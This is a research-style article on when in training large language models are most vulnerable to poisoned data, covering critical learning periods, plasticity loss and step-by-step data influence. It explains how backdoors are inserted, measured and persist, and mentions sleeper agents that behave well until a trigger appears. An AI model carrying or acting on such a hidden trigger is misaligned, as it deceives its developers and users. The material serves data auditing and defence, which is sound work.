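# Critical learning periods and when models are most vulnerable to poisoned data

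## Training phases, poisoned data and three meanings of vulnerability

Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in a model's training data to change its behaviour. Large language models are an obvious target because their developers train them on trillions of words written by strangers, far more than anyone could read. Checking that data takes time and money, so if poison does more harm at some points in training than at others, developers should most carefully check the data used at those points.

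Two lines of research suggest opposite places to look for poisoned data. Experiments on critical learning periods, when a temporary fault in the training data causes a deficit that later good data does not repair, suggest that early data affects a network permanently. Experiments on forgetting suggest that networks gradually lose what they learned long ago, so the latest data has the most influence. The Allen Institute for AI has already acted on the second idea. For its open family of language models, described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), it searched for leaked test questions mainly in the data for the later part of training, because earlier studies had found memorisation strongest near the end. An auditor looking for poison could do the same, or could reason from critical periods and search the earliest data instead. Which approach is right for poison depends partly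 on how training works and partly on what "most harm" means.

### From random parameters to a deployed model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn a passage of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The parameters start out random and the predictions are worthless. Training then repeats a single operation, gradient descent. The training program takes a batch of examples, measures how poorly the model predicts them, and calculates for each parameter whether a small increase would make that error larger or smaller, and by how much. These slopes make up the gradient. The program then moves every parameter a short way in the direction that reduces the error:

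new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets how far each step goes. Developers usually raise it from near zero over the first few thousand steps, since large steps from a random start tend to be unstable, and lower it later so that the model can settle. Each gradient depends on the parameters that all the earlier batches have produced, so the same document can move the model in a different direction and by a different amount depending on when it appears in training.

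Developers apply this operation in several phases. The table shows these phases for the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think, with figures from Ettinger and colleagues. It gives learning rates as a share of the highest pretraining rate. Batch sizes and error measures also change between phases, so the shares only roughly indicate how far each phase moves the model.

| Phase | Amount of data | Where it comes from | Learning rate |
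|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | Web pages (76%), academic PDFs (14%), code (7%), some mathematics and encyclopaedias | Rises over 2,000 steps, then falls along a curve to 10% |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | Machine-written mathematics, code and question-answer pairs; the best-rated web pages and PDFs | Restarts at 69%, falls in a straight line to zero |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens | Long documents mixed with midtraining data | Climbs back to 69%, falls to zero |
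| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27 million examples | Prompts from public collections, with answers by other models | About 17% |
| Preference training | 150,000 pairs of answers | One answer from a strong model, one from a weak model | Peaks at 0.03%, then falls |
| Reinforcement learning | 105,000 prompts | The model's own answers, scored by programs and by another model | Constant at 0.3% |

Pretraining gives the model most of its knowledge and its command of language, and it is the phase in which human inspection of the data is least realistic. Ettinger and colleagues started from 252.6 billion web documents and still had 9.7 billion after automatic filtering and deduplication. Newer recipes are larger. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence reports training four of its six models on about 22 trillion tokens each and generating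 roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives 7.1 trillion tokens for a single model.

These recipes also treat the learning rate differently. The Olmo rate declines through most of pretraining. Instella-MoE's stays at its peak for most of the run and drops only in a final stretch. All but the smallest of the K2 models finish pretraining at their full peak rate, and the team then averages several late checkpoints (saved copies of the model) to get much the same effect as a decline. So the Olmo model would train on a poisoned page in the last hundredth of pretraining at about a tenth of its peak learning rate, while one of those K2 models would train on it at the full peak. Advice about "late pretraining" that held for one recipe could easily fail for the other.

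Midtraining continues the same next-token prediction on a much smaller, selected set of data. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, the learning rate jumps nearly sevenfold at the start of this phase and then falls to zero. The K2 Team uses far more tokens for midtraining, about 1.9 trillion, and the learning rate climbs back to its pretraining peak before declining to a tenth of it. A document in midtraining therefore differs from one in early pretraining in several ways. It comes later in training, under a restarted learning rate and among selected documents, and it may take the form of a question and answer. If poison turned out to work unusually well in midtraining, any of these differences could be the reason.

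Data introduced late in training also doesn't always have the expected effect. Ettinger and colleagues compared two midtraining runs, one with leaked test questions and one without. Removing the leaks noticeably lowered scores on some tests, including DROP, a reading-comprehension test. But the leaked data also included all of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the model did better on that test without the leak. They suggest this is because the leaked problems had a different format from the test, an explanation they take from the developers of another open model.

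The remaining phases, together called post-training, turn a text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers to prompts. Preference training uses two answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring program or another model grades them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The developer then tests the model and deploys it.

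The order of these phases varies. For its largest model, the K2 Team ran reinforcement learning before supervised fine-tuning. It trained separate copies for five kinds of task, merged them, and then fine-tuned the merged model on 330 billion tokens. That model's last training data was therefore a set of written demonstrations, while Olmo 3 Think's was its own scored attempts.

Some of the arithmetic of training does favour recent data. Most recipes shrink every parameter slightly at each step, a practice called weight decay. *K2-Horizon* expresses its speed as a timescale,

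τ = 1 / (η λ T),

where η is the peak learning rate, λ the strength of the decay and T the number of steps. The result is the fraction of the run over which the decay discounts earlier parameter values. With the settings for the 32-billion-parameter model (η = 0.00015, λ = 0.06, T = 1.1 million), τ comes to about 0.1. Taken alone, then, weight decay would cut any change from the first tenth of pretraining to less than a thousandth of its original size by the end. That sounds like a victory for recency, but the calculation leaves out the indirect route. Every later gradient depends on where the earlier steps left the model, and later training may keep reinforcing a feature that an early batch happened to start. Whether it does so for poison is a matter for experiment.

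### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a trigger appears in its input. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used a harmless example in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. Their model continues English text in English until it reaches a particular phrase, which is the trigger, and then it switches to German.

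The attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the model shows the backdoor behaviour, here switching to German. This measure is not enough on its own, because a model that always wrote German would score 100%. Souly and colleagues therefore also measured how often the model stays in English when no trigger is present (clean accuracy) and when the prompt contains a phrase that only resembles the trigger. A precise backdoor scores high on all three measures.

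Results also depend on how many tries each test allows. Souly and colleagues counted every triggered output separately in their language-switch tests. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that run commands on a computer. Their headline figures count a test as a success if the behaviour appears at least once in 32 tries, because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and an attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable, but it can make the figures much higher. If a backdoor fires with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in 32 is 1 − (1 − p)³². A backdoor that fires on 1% of single tries would score about 28% on this measure, and one that fires on 5% would score about 81%. We would therefore learn very little about timing by comparing a 32-try figure for one phase with a single-try figure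 for another.

Not all poisoning creates a backdoor. An attacker may instead use wrong labels or corrupted text to make a model worse at everything. This damage has no trigger and tends to show up in the developer's ordinary tests, whereas a good backdoor doesn't affect the results. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. An attack counts as a backdoor because it has a trigger, however severe the behaviour. Souly and colleagues also trained models to produce gibberish, but only after a trigger, so this too was a backdoor.

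The critical-period argument applies less directly to backdoors. A critical period concerns a deficit, which is an ability that a network fails to develop because its early data was faulty. A backdoor is an extra behaviour in a network whose abilities are otherwise intact. Early training could therefore decide whether a network has a deficit but have little effect on whether it learns a backdoor.

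### Acquisition, persistence and access

"When is a model most vulnerable?" runs together three questions, and much of the apparent disagreement about timing comes from answering different ones.

Acquisition is how readily a model learns a backdoor at a given point in training, measured by the number of poisoned examples it needs. Most of Souly and colleagues' experiments study acquisition. They found that about 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor models of very different sizes. A low number means that a backdoor is easy to insert at that point, but it doesn't show whether any of the backdoor will remain after another trillion tokens of training.

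Persistence is how much of a learned backdoor survives later training. Research on forgetting suggests that poison from early pretraining is unlikely to persist because so much clean data follows it, but critical-period research gives some reason to doubt this. Persistence also makes sleeper agents possible. These are models that behave well throughout training and testing but badly once a trigger appears. Persistence needs to be measured carefully because a backdoor may not fade steadily after a model learns it. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor barely showed at the end of pretraining, when the model did not yet know the conversation format used in the tests. It emerged only after the model learned that format through clean supervised fine-tuning. A developer who tested for the backdoor before fine-tuning might have concluded that the poisoning had failed.

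Access is how easily an outsider can get data into a training phase unnoticed. It depends on suppliers, filters and staff, and hardly at all on how networks learn. Hu and colleagues assume that outsiders can reach only the pretraining data, because anyone can publish a web page while companies usually curate post-training data in private. However, Souly and colleagues point out that fine-tuning data often comes from external contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied this route much less.

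An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose an attacker wants the model to switch to German, and in each phase a certain number of poisoned examples makes it do so in 90% of single tries immediately afterwards. Later training then weakens the backdoor.

| Phase | Poisoned examples needed | Attack success rate at deployment | Outsider's examples that get past the filters |
|---|---|---|---|
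| Pretraining | 400 | 40% | 1 in 2 |
| Midtraining | 100 | 70% | 1 in 100 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 20 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |

A model acquires a backdoor most easily in supervised fine-tuning, where 20 poisoned examples are enough. Backdoors learned in midtraining persist best, perhaps because the later phases work directly on how the model answers prompts and so disturb whatever fine-tuning has just taught it. Outsiders have the easiest access in pretraining, even though the model learns the backdoor least readily there. To get enough examples through, an outsider would have to submit about 800 to the pretraining data, 10,000 to midtraining or 200,000 to fine-tuning.

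Small changes to the case would alter this ranking. If the midtraining filters let through one example in five, the outsider would need only 500 submissions there and would get the more durable backdoor, even though the model learns in the same way as before. A contractor who writes the fine-tuning data already has access and needs only 20 examples, but the resulting backdoor would work only one time in ten.

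## Experiments on critical learning periods in neural networks

The idea of a critical period comes from research on animals. In the 1960s Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel covered one eye of young kittens, and the kittens permanently lost vision in that eye. Later experimenters deprived kittens of sight in one eye for only 10 to 12 days, starting at different ages, and found that the same deprivation did far more harm at some ages than at others. Similarly, a cataract in infancy can leave a child with poor vision even after surgeons remove it, and the outcome is worse if the cataract began earlier or lasted longer. Some kinds of adjustment stay possible for life, though. Adults, for example, adapt quickly to seeing the world upside down.

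Biologists usually attribute critical periods to chemical changes that reduce the brain's plasticity, its capacity to form new connections. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) found very similar periods in artificial neural networks, which have no such chemistry.

### Blurred images and lasting damage

They trained an image-recognition network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships. For the first part of training, they imitated a cataract by shrinking each image from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging it again, which destroyed the fine detail. They then switched to clear images for another 160 epochs (passes through the training set), so every network had the same amount of clean training regardless of what came before.

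Networks that saw blurred images for more than about 40 to 60 epochs never became as accurate as a network that saw only clear images. The worst made about three times as many errors. This gap remained even after about 160 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images without blur, or about 8 million views of clear images.

This experiment can't separate the effect of timing from that of duration, because a blur that ends later has also lasted longer. Achille and colleagues therefore fixed the blur at 40 epochs and varied when it began. The most harmful blur began early in training but not at the very start, around epoch 30, in the middle of the period when accuracy normally rises fastest. Blur introduced after accuracy had levelled off did little or no harm.

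They also tried other faults, and the type of fault turned out to matter as much as its timing.

| Temporary fault | What the network can still learn | Lasting damage |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred images | Broad shapes and colours, but no fine detail | Severe |
| White noise in place of images | Nothing about real images | Milder than blur |
| Upside-down images | Shapes and fine detail, in the wrong orientation | Almost none |
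| Permuted labels (every cat labelled "ship", for example) | All the visual features, under the wrong names | Almost none |

Noise does less harm than blur because a network can classify blurred images fairly well by shape and colour, so it settles on features that ignore fine detail. Noisy images allow no such partial solution. There is again a parallel in animals, since rearing them in complete darkness can lengthen the critical period and leave milder effects. Permuted labels matter most for poisoning, because they make nearly every answer wrong yet cause almost no lasting damage. The network still learns useful features while the labels are wrong, and afterwards it only has to attach the right names to those features.

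The critical period also appeared in other types of network, with another dataset and another training algorithm, and it was more pronounced in deeper networks. Achille and colleagues lowered the learning rate by 3% after every epoch, so a network whose blur ended at epoch 100 began training on clean images at about 5% of the original rate. It may have failed to recover simply because its steps had become too small. They repeated the experiment with a constant rate and still found a critical period, though a longer one. But the constant rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the main experiment's starting rate, so this didn't show whether large steps could repair the damage.

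*On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (Pawlak, 2025) tested large steps by reproducing the original effect, then resetting the learning rate to its initial value when the clear images arrived. This nearly closed the gap. Higher restart rates gave better recovery, and restarting at a very low rate made the gap wider. The damage is therefore permanent only under certain learning-rate schedules. The training recipes for Olmo 3 and the K2 models both raise the learning rate again before midtraining, which might undo some early damage, though results from a small image classifier may not carry over to language models.

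### Fisher information and the loss of plasticity

To explain why the networks stopped adapting, Achille and colleagues measured how strongly a network's predictions depended on its parameters. Suppose we change the parameters w by a small amount δ. The predicted probabilities then shift, and a standard measure of the shift, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is approximately

½ δᵀ F δ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix. If p(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to label y for image x, then

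F = average of g gᵀ, with g = the gradient of log p(y | x) with respect to w.

The average runs over the images in the dataset and over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. The matrix is far too large to compute for a real network, so they used its trace, which is the average squared length of g. A high trace means that small changes to the parameters change the predictions a lot. A parameter with low Fisher information could be changed, or even removed, with little effect on the predictions.

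This quantity rose sharply in the early epochs and then fell, even as accuracy continued to rise slowly. The network's sensitivity to blur followed nearly the same curve. Achille and colleagues call the rise a memorisation phase and the fall a forgetting phase, in which the network drops redundant connections and discards irrelevant detail.

Their account of lost plasticity rests mainly on what happened in individual layers. With clear images, the middle layers came to hold most of the Fisher information, but with blurred images it gathered in the higher layers, which process the image as a whole. The network shifted information back towards the middle if the blur ended early, but the distribution hardly changed if it ended late. The same failure was visible in the first layer, where the filters, the small patterns the layer detects in an image, stayed smooth after a long blur and never became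 sensitive to fine detail.

Fisher information also approximates how sharply the error curves around the network's current parameters. Achille and colleagues therefore picture early training as a passage through narrow bottlenecks into a wide valley. A network trained on the wrong data during this passage ends up in the wrong valley and can't easily leave. Pawlak's result fits this picture reasonably well, since larger steps would help a network climb out.

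The evidence for this account is mostly correlational. Sensitivity and Fisher information peak together, but Achille and colleagues did not change the information directly to see whether the critical period moved. Part of the fall in Fisher information may also come from the classifier becoming more confident about its training images, which tends to lower the information whether or not the network has lost the ability to reorganise. For example, if a model with one parameter w predicts "yes" with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), its Fisher information is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The layer-by-layer results are harder to explain by rising confidence, so they are better evidence for the account.

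### Why one feature shuts out another

In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) looked for the simplest network that would still show the effect. A deep linear network omits the nonlinear function that ordinary networks apply between layers, so its layers multiply into a single matrix and it can only do what one layer could do. It still learns in a nonlinear way, but one simple enough to describe with equations.

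Their first model has two pathways from input to output, like two eyes. Either pathway can supply any feature of the data, and the network adds their contributions. Call the full strength of one feature s, and let a and b be the amounts that pathways A and B supply. If each pathway has D layers that all start at the same scale, the equations reduce to

speed at which a grows ∝ D × a^(2 − 2/D) × (s − a − b),

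with a matching equation for b. The last factor is the part of the feature that the network still lacks. When A has supplied nearly all of it, this factor is close to zero, and B receives almost no gradient. That is how a feature learned first in one place shuts out the same feature elsewhere.

The middle factor explains the role of depth. Suppose B has been blocked for a while, so a = 1 and b = 0.01. With one layer, the exponent is zero and the two pathways grow equally fast. With two layers, A grows 100 times as fast as B, and with four layers, 1,000 times as fast. In a deep network, a small early lead therefore lets one pathway dominate almost completely, even though the network's capacity to learn has not changed.

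Simulations with four-layer pathways and a constant learning rate confirmed this. When Kleinman and colleagues blocked B for the first 150 epochs, A learned every feature. A block of the same length starting at epoch 400 affected only the weaker features, which the network had not yet learned, and a block starting at epoch 750 had no noticeable effect. They also reproduced a 1972 experiment in which the anatomist Ray Guillery covered one of an animal's eyes and damaged a small area of the other. The covered eye later took over only the part of the visual field that the damaged area could no longer serve. In the model, B likewise learned only the one feature removed from A.

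In all these simulations, blocking a pathway changed where the network stored a feature, but the network's output was still correct in the end. To study lasting errors, Kleinman and colleagues turned to matrix completion, the task of filling in the missing entries of a table, such as film ratings, assuming that a few underlying patterns explain the whole table. They trained a network on a 100-by-100 table with ten underlying patterns and then switched to a different table with five. They showed it 2,000 of the 10,000 entries and tested it on the whole table.

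The longer a deep network had trained on the first table, the worse it did on the second, even after 30,000 further epochs. Some patterns from the first table survived because they could help fit the 2,000 known entries and those entries didn't rule them out. A one-layer network showed no such effect, and neither did a deep network that had started with a simpler table of two patterns. Training on 3,000 or 4,000 entries eliminated the harm, so in this model early learning lasts only when the later data are too sparse to rule it out.

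### Locating the end of the period

The original method for finding a critical period requires many full training runs. *One Period to Rule Them All* (Fukase, Gama and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to find the period's end during a single run. The researchers track the cosine distance between the network's current parameters and their random starting values, which measures how far the parameters have turned from their original direction. They rescale this distance and the number of epochs, then fit a straight line to each window of five epochs. They take the period to end when the line's slope drops below 45 degrees, which means the rescaled distance is growing more slowly than the rescaled number of epochs.

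To check the method, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 with three randomly altered copies of every image, and made 200 versions that each switched back to one copy per image at a different epoch. The extra copies had delivered most of their benefit by epoch 24 of 200, the same epoch at which the slope fell below 45 degrees. They had picked that threshold because it seemed to mark a turning point in early experiments, so the exact match is weaker evidence for the method. But the rule also worked fairly well across five image datasets, where it cut training time by between 49% and 66%, with changes in accuracy ranging from a loss of 2.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.0.

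Fukase and colleagues define the end of the critical period as the point when extra data stops helping, whereas Achille and colleagues define it as the point when bad data stops doing lasting harm. These points could easily fall at different times. Fukase and colleagues also found that late data can still matter. After the period ended, they cut the training data to a random 1% per epoch. Restoring the full data for the final epoch alone raised accuracy by up to 2 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 11 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. An auditor who stopped checking at epoch 24 would have missed the data in that final epoch.

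### Language models

Critical periods may work differently in language models than in these image classifiers, because language models train on most of their text only once or a few times and never predict the next word with certainty. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) tested language models for two effects seen in humans. People who start a second language late usually master it less well, and adults who leave their home country rarely forget their first language.

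Researchers trained two small models, GPT-2 (137 million parameters) and RoBERTa (125 million), on 600 million tokens of German or Finnish and 600 million of English. Some models alternated between the two languages from the start. Others made six passes through the German or Finnish text before seeing any English, then six passes through the English text. If language models had a critical period like the human one, the models that started English later should have done worse in it.

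The models that started English only after training on a first language did slightly better in English than the models that had alternated between the two. They also forgot nearly all of their first language, which human adults don't do. The researchers then lengthened training from 6 to 48 passes per language, in case the first language needed longer to become fixed. The late starters still did about as well in English as the others and still lost much of their first language. A human-like pattern appeared only when the researchers penalized changes to the parameters that mattered most for the first language, which they identified with Fisher information. With the penalty, the models kept more of their first language and learned the second much less well.

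This counts against the idea that any successful learner becomes fixed in what it learns first. It is weaker evidence about faulty data, because German is not a damaged form of English. Much of what a model learns from one language helps with the other, much as upside-down images still teach a classifier about edges and shapes. Early text with some basic kind of structure removed would be a closer equivalent of blurred images, but Constantinescu and colleagues did not test that.

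In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) simulated children who lose their first language after being adopted abroad. They trained speech-recognition models on German, French or English, then switched abruptly to another of the three. They kept the learning rate constant after an initial rise, so that a falling rate couldn't preserve the first language. When they switched from German to French, German accuracy fell within 4,000 steps to 25.9%, barely above the 25.4% that a model scored on scrambled audio. French accuracy eventually reached 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for a model trained only on French.

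By these measures, the models had not retained German, and early training on it had done no lasting harm. But the four lowest of the twelve encoder layers still contained traces of German, and the models relearned it to a set standard in 14% fewer steps than models that had never been trained on it. When the researchers swapped the lowest layers with those of a French-only model, much of the advantage went with them. Behavioural tests can therefore miss traces of earlier training. In this experiment, though, even the shortest early exposure tested was 3,400 steps of training on only the first language.

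In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for a gradual loss of plasticity over a long training run. They trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each language per cycle. After every cycle, they copied the model and measured how quickly the copy learned Vietnamese. The two smallest models became slower learners right after the first cycle. A model with 83 million parameters began to slow only after the seventh, or about 280 billion tokens. The largest model at first got better at learning Vietnamese, by more than 1.5%, and declined later. Size delayed the loss, but with diminishing returns, and the loss also appeared when the languages were mixed throughout training. The larger models stayed adaptable for a very long time, which is close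 to the reverse of a critical period that closes early.

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) describe a different problem that heavily pretrained models can have, which they call catastrophic overtraining. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an older open model with a billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it was up to 3% worse on a test of instruction-following and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. They did not find this effect in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

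The longer a model trains, the more a given amount of change to its parameters damages what it already knows. Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 million to 90 million parameters on up to 128 billion tokens, then added equal amounts of random noise to their parameters. The noise worsened predictions more in models that had trained longer.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace this fragility largely to the falling learning rate. They studied SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers held the rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it near the end. Fine-tuning changed the model's internal representations by about the same amount at every checkpoint until the rate began to fall, and by much more after that. Forgetting jumped at the same point. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic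 Forgetting* (2026) supports this account with evidence that a high peak learning rate makes models less sensitive to later fine-tuning. The SmolLM3 evidence is correlational, as Rofin and colleagues acknowledge. Springer's small models also became more fragile with more data even though they all ended at a learning rate of zero, but longer runs also spend more steps at low rates.

These results also raise doubts about whether the Fisher information explanation of critical periods applies to language models. Rofin and colleagues estimated sensitivity by adding random noise to the parameters and measuring how much the predictions changed. For small amounts of noise, this change is proportional to the trace of the Fisher information. In the image classifiers, the trace rose early and then fell, and the fall marked the end of the critical period. In two language models, the estimate stayed flat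 while the learning rate was constant, then rose steeply when the rate was lowered. The fall was missing, perhaps because a language model never predicts the next word as confidently as a classifier labels a familiar photograph.

### From deficits to backdoors

Even if language models do have a critical period for some kinds of faulty data, early poison wouldn't necessarily be the most dangerous. Achille and colleagues blurred every image for dozens of epochs, whereas a backdoor needs very little data. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) described attackers who add only a few samples to a training set, and Souly and colleagues needed about 250 documents. Among the 9.7 billion web documents that remained after filtering for Olmo 3, 250 would be about one in 39 million. So few documents won't stop a network from learning basic features, whenever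 they appear in training.

*Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) notes that a backdoor also leaves performance on clean test data intact. To cause a lasting deficit instead, an attacker would have to corrupt much of the early training data, which would probably ruin the model's early test scores.

Pawlak first trained a network on data in which only the images of selected classes were corrupted, in one case a single class out of ten, and then trained it on clean data. The network later misclassified many clean images from other classes as the corrupted class, even though its overall accuracy remained high. Resetting the learning rate helped less than it had with a general blur. This shows that limited corruption early in training can cause lasting errors that are not apparent from average accuracy. However, even a single class made up a tenth of the data, and Pawlak did not use a trigger or vary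 the timing of this narrower corruption.

Of the original experiments, those with permuted labels seem closest to a backdoor, because both attach a wrong response to features that the network can otherwise use normally. In Souly's language-switch test, the model already had to know some German before a trigger could make it switch. Networks recovered quickly from permuted labels, even when all the labels had been wrong. If the same were true of backdoors, those planted early would disappear with further training.

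There is good reason to doubt that it does. After the labels return to normal, every picture of a cat directly corrects the learned error of labeling cats as ships. Clean text almost never contains a rare trigger, so it rarely corrects the model's response to one. Kleinman's table-filling network kept its old patterns in this situation, where the later data did not rule them out. An early backdoor might therefore survive because the later data do not correct it, with no need for a special period of early sensitivity. However, clean training keeps changing the parameters that the backdoor shares with the model's other behavior, and may erase the backdoor as a side effect.

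The results on overtraining suggest another possibility. If checkpoints change more for a given amount of fine-tuning after the learning rate has fallen, they might acquire a backdoor from fewer examples and then lose it more easily in the next phase. If there is a critical period, poisoned data seen during the early stretch of rapid learning should have lasting effects. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to insert the same poisoned examples at different points in training, hold the learning rate fixed at those points, and measure the attack success rate immediately afterwards and at the end of training.

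## Calculating how much an example counts by when it is seen

Inserting the same poison at many points in training takes a lot of compute, because each point needs its own training run. It takes less compute to train once, keep records, and calculate how the final model would have differed without a particular example at the step that used it. This difference is the example's data influence, and it can vary from one step to another. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) calculated it across the pretraining of a small language model, using a formula that Satoshi Hara and colleagues introduced in 2019.

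### Following one example through training

Suppose two training runs start from the same random parameters and use the same batches in the same order, except that the second run skips one example at step s. We want to know how far apart their final parameters are, and how much this gap changes the model's error on some test.

The runs are identical until step s. At that step, the example moves the first run's parameters by −η(s) g, where η(s) is the learning rate at step s and g is the gradient of the example's error. The second run lacks this move, so the gap between them (second minus first) is

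gap after step s = η(s) g.

Both runs then use the same batches again, but from slightly different parameters, so their gradients differ too. If the gap is small, the gradients at step k differ by about H(k) × gap. Here H(k) is the Hessian of that step's batch, a matrix that describes how quickly the slope of the error changes as the parameters move, or how curved the error is. The second run therefore moves by an extra −η(k) H(k) × gap, which leaves

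new gap = (I − η(k) H(k)) × old gap,

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. Every later step multiplies the gap by another factor of this kind. If T is the last step, then

final gap ≈ (I − η(T) H(T)) × … × (I − η(s+1) H(s+1)) × η(s) g.

To turn this into a change in performance, we take the gradient of the test error at the final parameters and project the gap onto it:

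influence ≈ (test gradient) · (final gap).

A positive result means that the error would have been higher without the example, so the example helped.

The learning rate and the example's gradient set the size of the initial change to the parameters. A passage that the model already predicts well has a small gradient, so it changes them very little. The long product describes how later training affects that initial change. Each later step shrinks the gap between the two runs in directions where the error curves upwards, and leaves it the same in flat directions. The test gradient then determines how much the remaining gap affects the chosen test. A change can last in full and still have no influence on a test that doesn't depend on the parameters it moved.

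Wang and colleagues approximate each Hessian using the gradients of the examples in its batch. Under this approximation, a later example shrinks the gap in proportion to how similar its gradient is to that of the skipped example. In their example, an early page about quantum computing loses more influence the more similar pages follow it. The model may still have learned the subject well when the early page has little influence, because it would have learned it from the later pages anyway.

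### A worked example

In this hypothetical case, a model with a single parameter trains for 1,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.1 for the first 900 and 0.01 for the last 100. We compare the effect of using an example at step 1 with the effect of using it at step 901. We assume that its gradient is equally large both times, and count the push it gives the parameter at step 1 as 1.

Suppose clean data gives the error a curvature of 0.05. Each step at the higher learning rate multiplies the gap by 1 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.995, and each step at the lower rate multiplies it by 0.9995. After 999 later steps, only about 0.010 of the early push is left. The late example's push starts at 0.1 because the learning rate is ten times lower, but it shrinks only to about 0.095. The late example therefore counts about nine times as much as the early one.

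Now suppose that the curvature is zero, as it would be for a trigger that never appears in clean data. Neither push decays, so the early example still counts 1 and the late one 0.1. The order is reversed, with the early example counting ten times as much as the late one. The two would count equally at a curvature of about 0.026.

Real backdoors probably fall between these cases, since they share parameters with the model's other behaviour. Weight decay of strength λ also shrinks a push, even where the curvature is zero. It multiplies every parameter by 1 − ηλ at each step, so in this example it has the same effect as adding λ to the curvature. A weight decay of 0.05 would bring the zero-curvature figures back to 0.010 and 0.095. Over a long pretraining run, this can greatly weaken the effect of early poison.

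### Why ordinary influence functions ignore timing

Researchers more often estimate the effect of removing an example with an influence function, which needs only the final model. Apart from a sign convention, it is

(test gradient) · H⁻¹ g,

with both gradients and the Hessian H of the whole training set calculated at the final parameters. The step number doesn't appear anywhere. Two copies of a document get the same score even if training used one in the first batch and the other in the last.

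Wang and colleagues show that this formula amounts to averaging an example's effect over all the steps at which training could have used it. With one parameter, a constant learning rate η and a constant curvature h, an example followed by j more steps has an effect proportional to η(1 − ηh)ʲ. Summing over all values of j gives about 1/h, which depends on neither the learning rate nor the example's position. To get the same result for a real network, they had to assume that the parameters and the curvature hardly change during training, which is far from true in pretraining. The formula also fails at zero curvature, where 1/h is infinite. Practitioners avoid this by adding a small constant to the curvature, but then the score for an untouched trigger depends heavily on that constant.

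To test the two methods, Wang and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, then retrained them with one example left out, repeating this for 100 chosen examples. For a convolutional network, the step-by-step scores had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the true effects when the example was removed from only the last pass through the data, and 0.68 when it was removed from every pass. In the same kind of test on a simpler network, ordinary influence functions had almost no correlation with the true effects. The networks were tiny and trained for at most ten passes, so we can't assume the same accuracy over the tens of thousands of steps in language-model training.

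### A high start, a low basin and a gradual rise

For their main measurement, Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-410M, an open language model with 410 million parameters, on 1% of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They saved a compressed gradient for every example during training. Afterwards, a program worked backwards from the last step to calculate each example's data value embedding, a vector that contains everything in the formula except the test gradient. The dot product of this vector and the gradient for a new test gives the example's influence on that test, without retraining the model.

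The test measure was error on held-out text from the Pile, with influence scores averaged within each batch. The scores were very high for a brief period at the start, when the model's error was dropping fastest. They then stayed low for a long time before gradually rising as training continued.

They attribute the high start to gradients that are very large at first and then shrink quickly. Early examples therefore change the model a lot, and the later steps that could shrink those changes have much less curvature. Once gradients level off, examples start with changes of similar size, and the changes from earlier examples have more later steps to shrink them, which produces the basin and the rise.

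The pattern also appeared when GPT-2 was trained from scratch on two datasets. But there was no rise at the end when an already pretrained GPT-2 continued training on the Pile. The rise returned when the pretrained model made three passes over a much smaller dataset, probably because it began to overfit. Late data in a continued run therefore doesn't automatically count for more, which matters for midtraining because it also continues from a trained model.

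Wang and colleagues then tested whether improving the data had more effect in the high-influence periods. At chosen steps, they drew twice as many examples as a batch needed and kept those whose gradients best matched the gradient of held-out text. Filtering for only the first 2,000 steps, less than 4% of training, gave about half the improvement of filtering throughout. Filtering for the first 2,000 steps and again after step 20,000 gave 96% of the full improvement.

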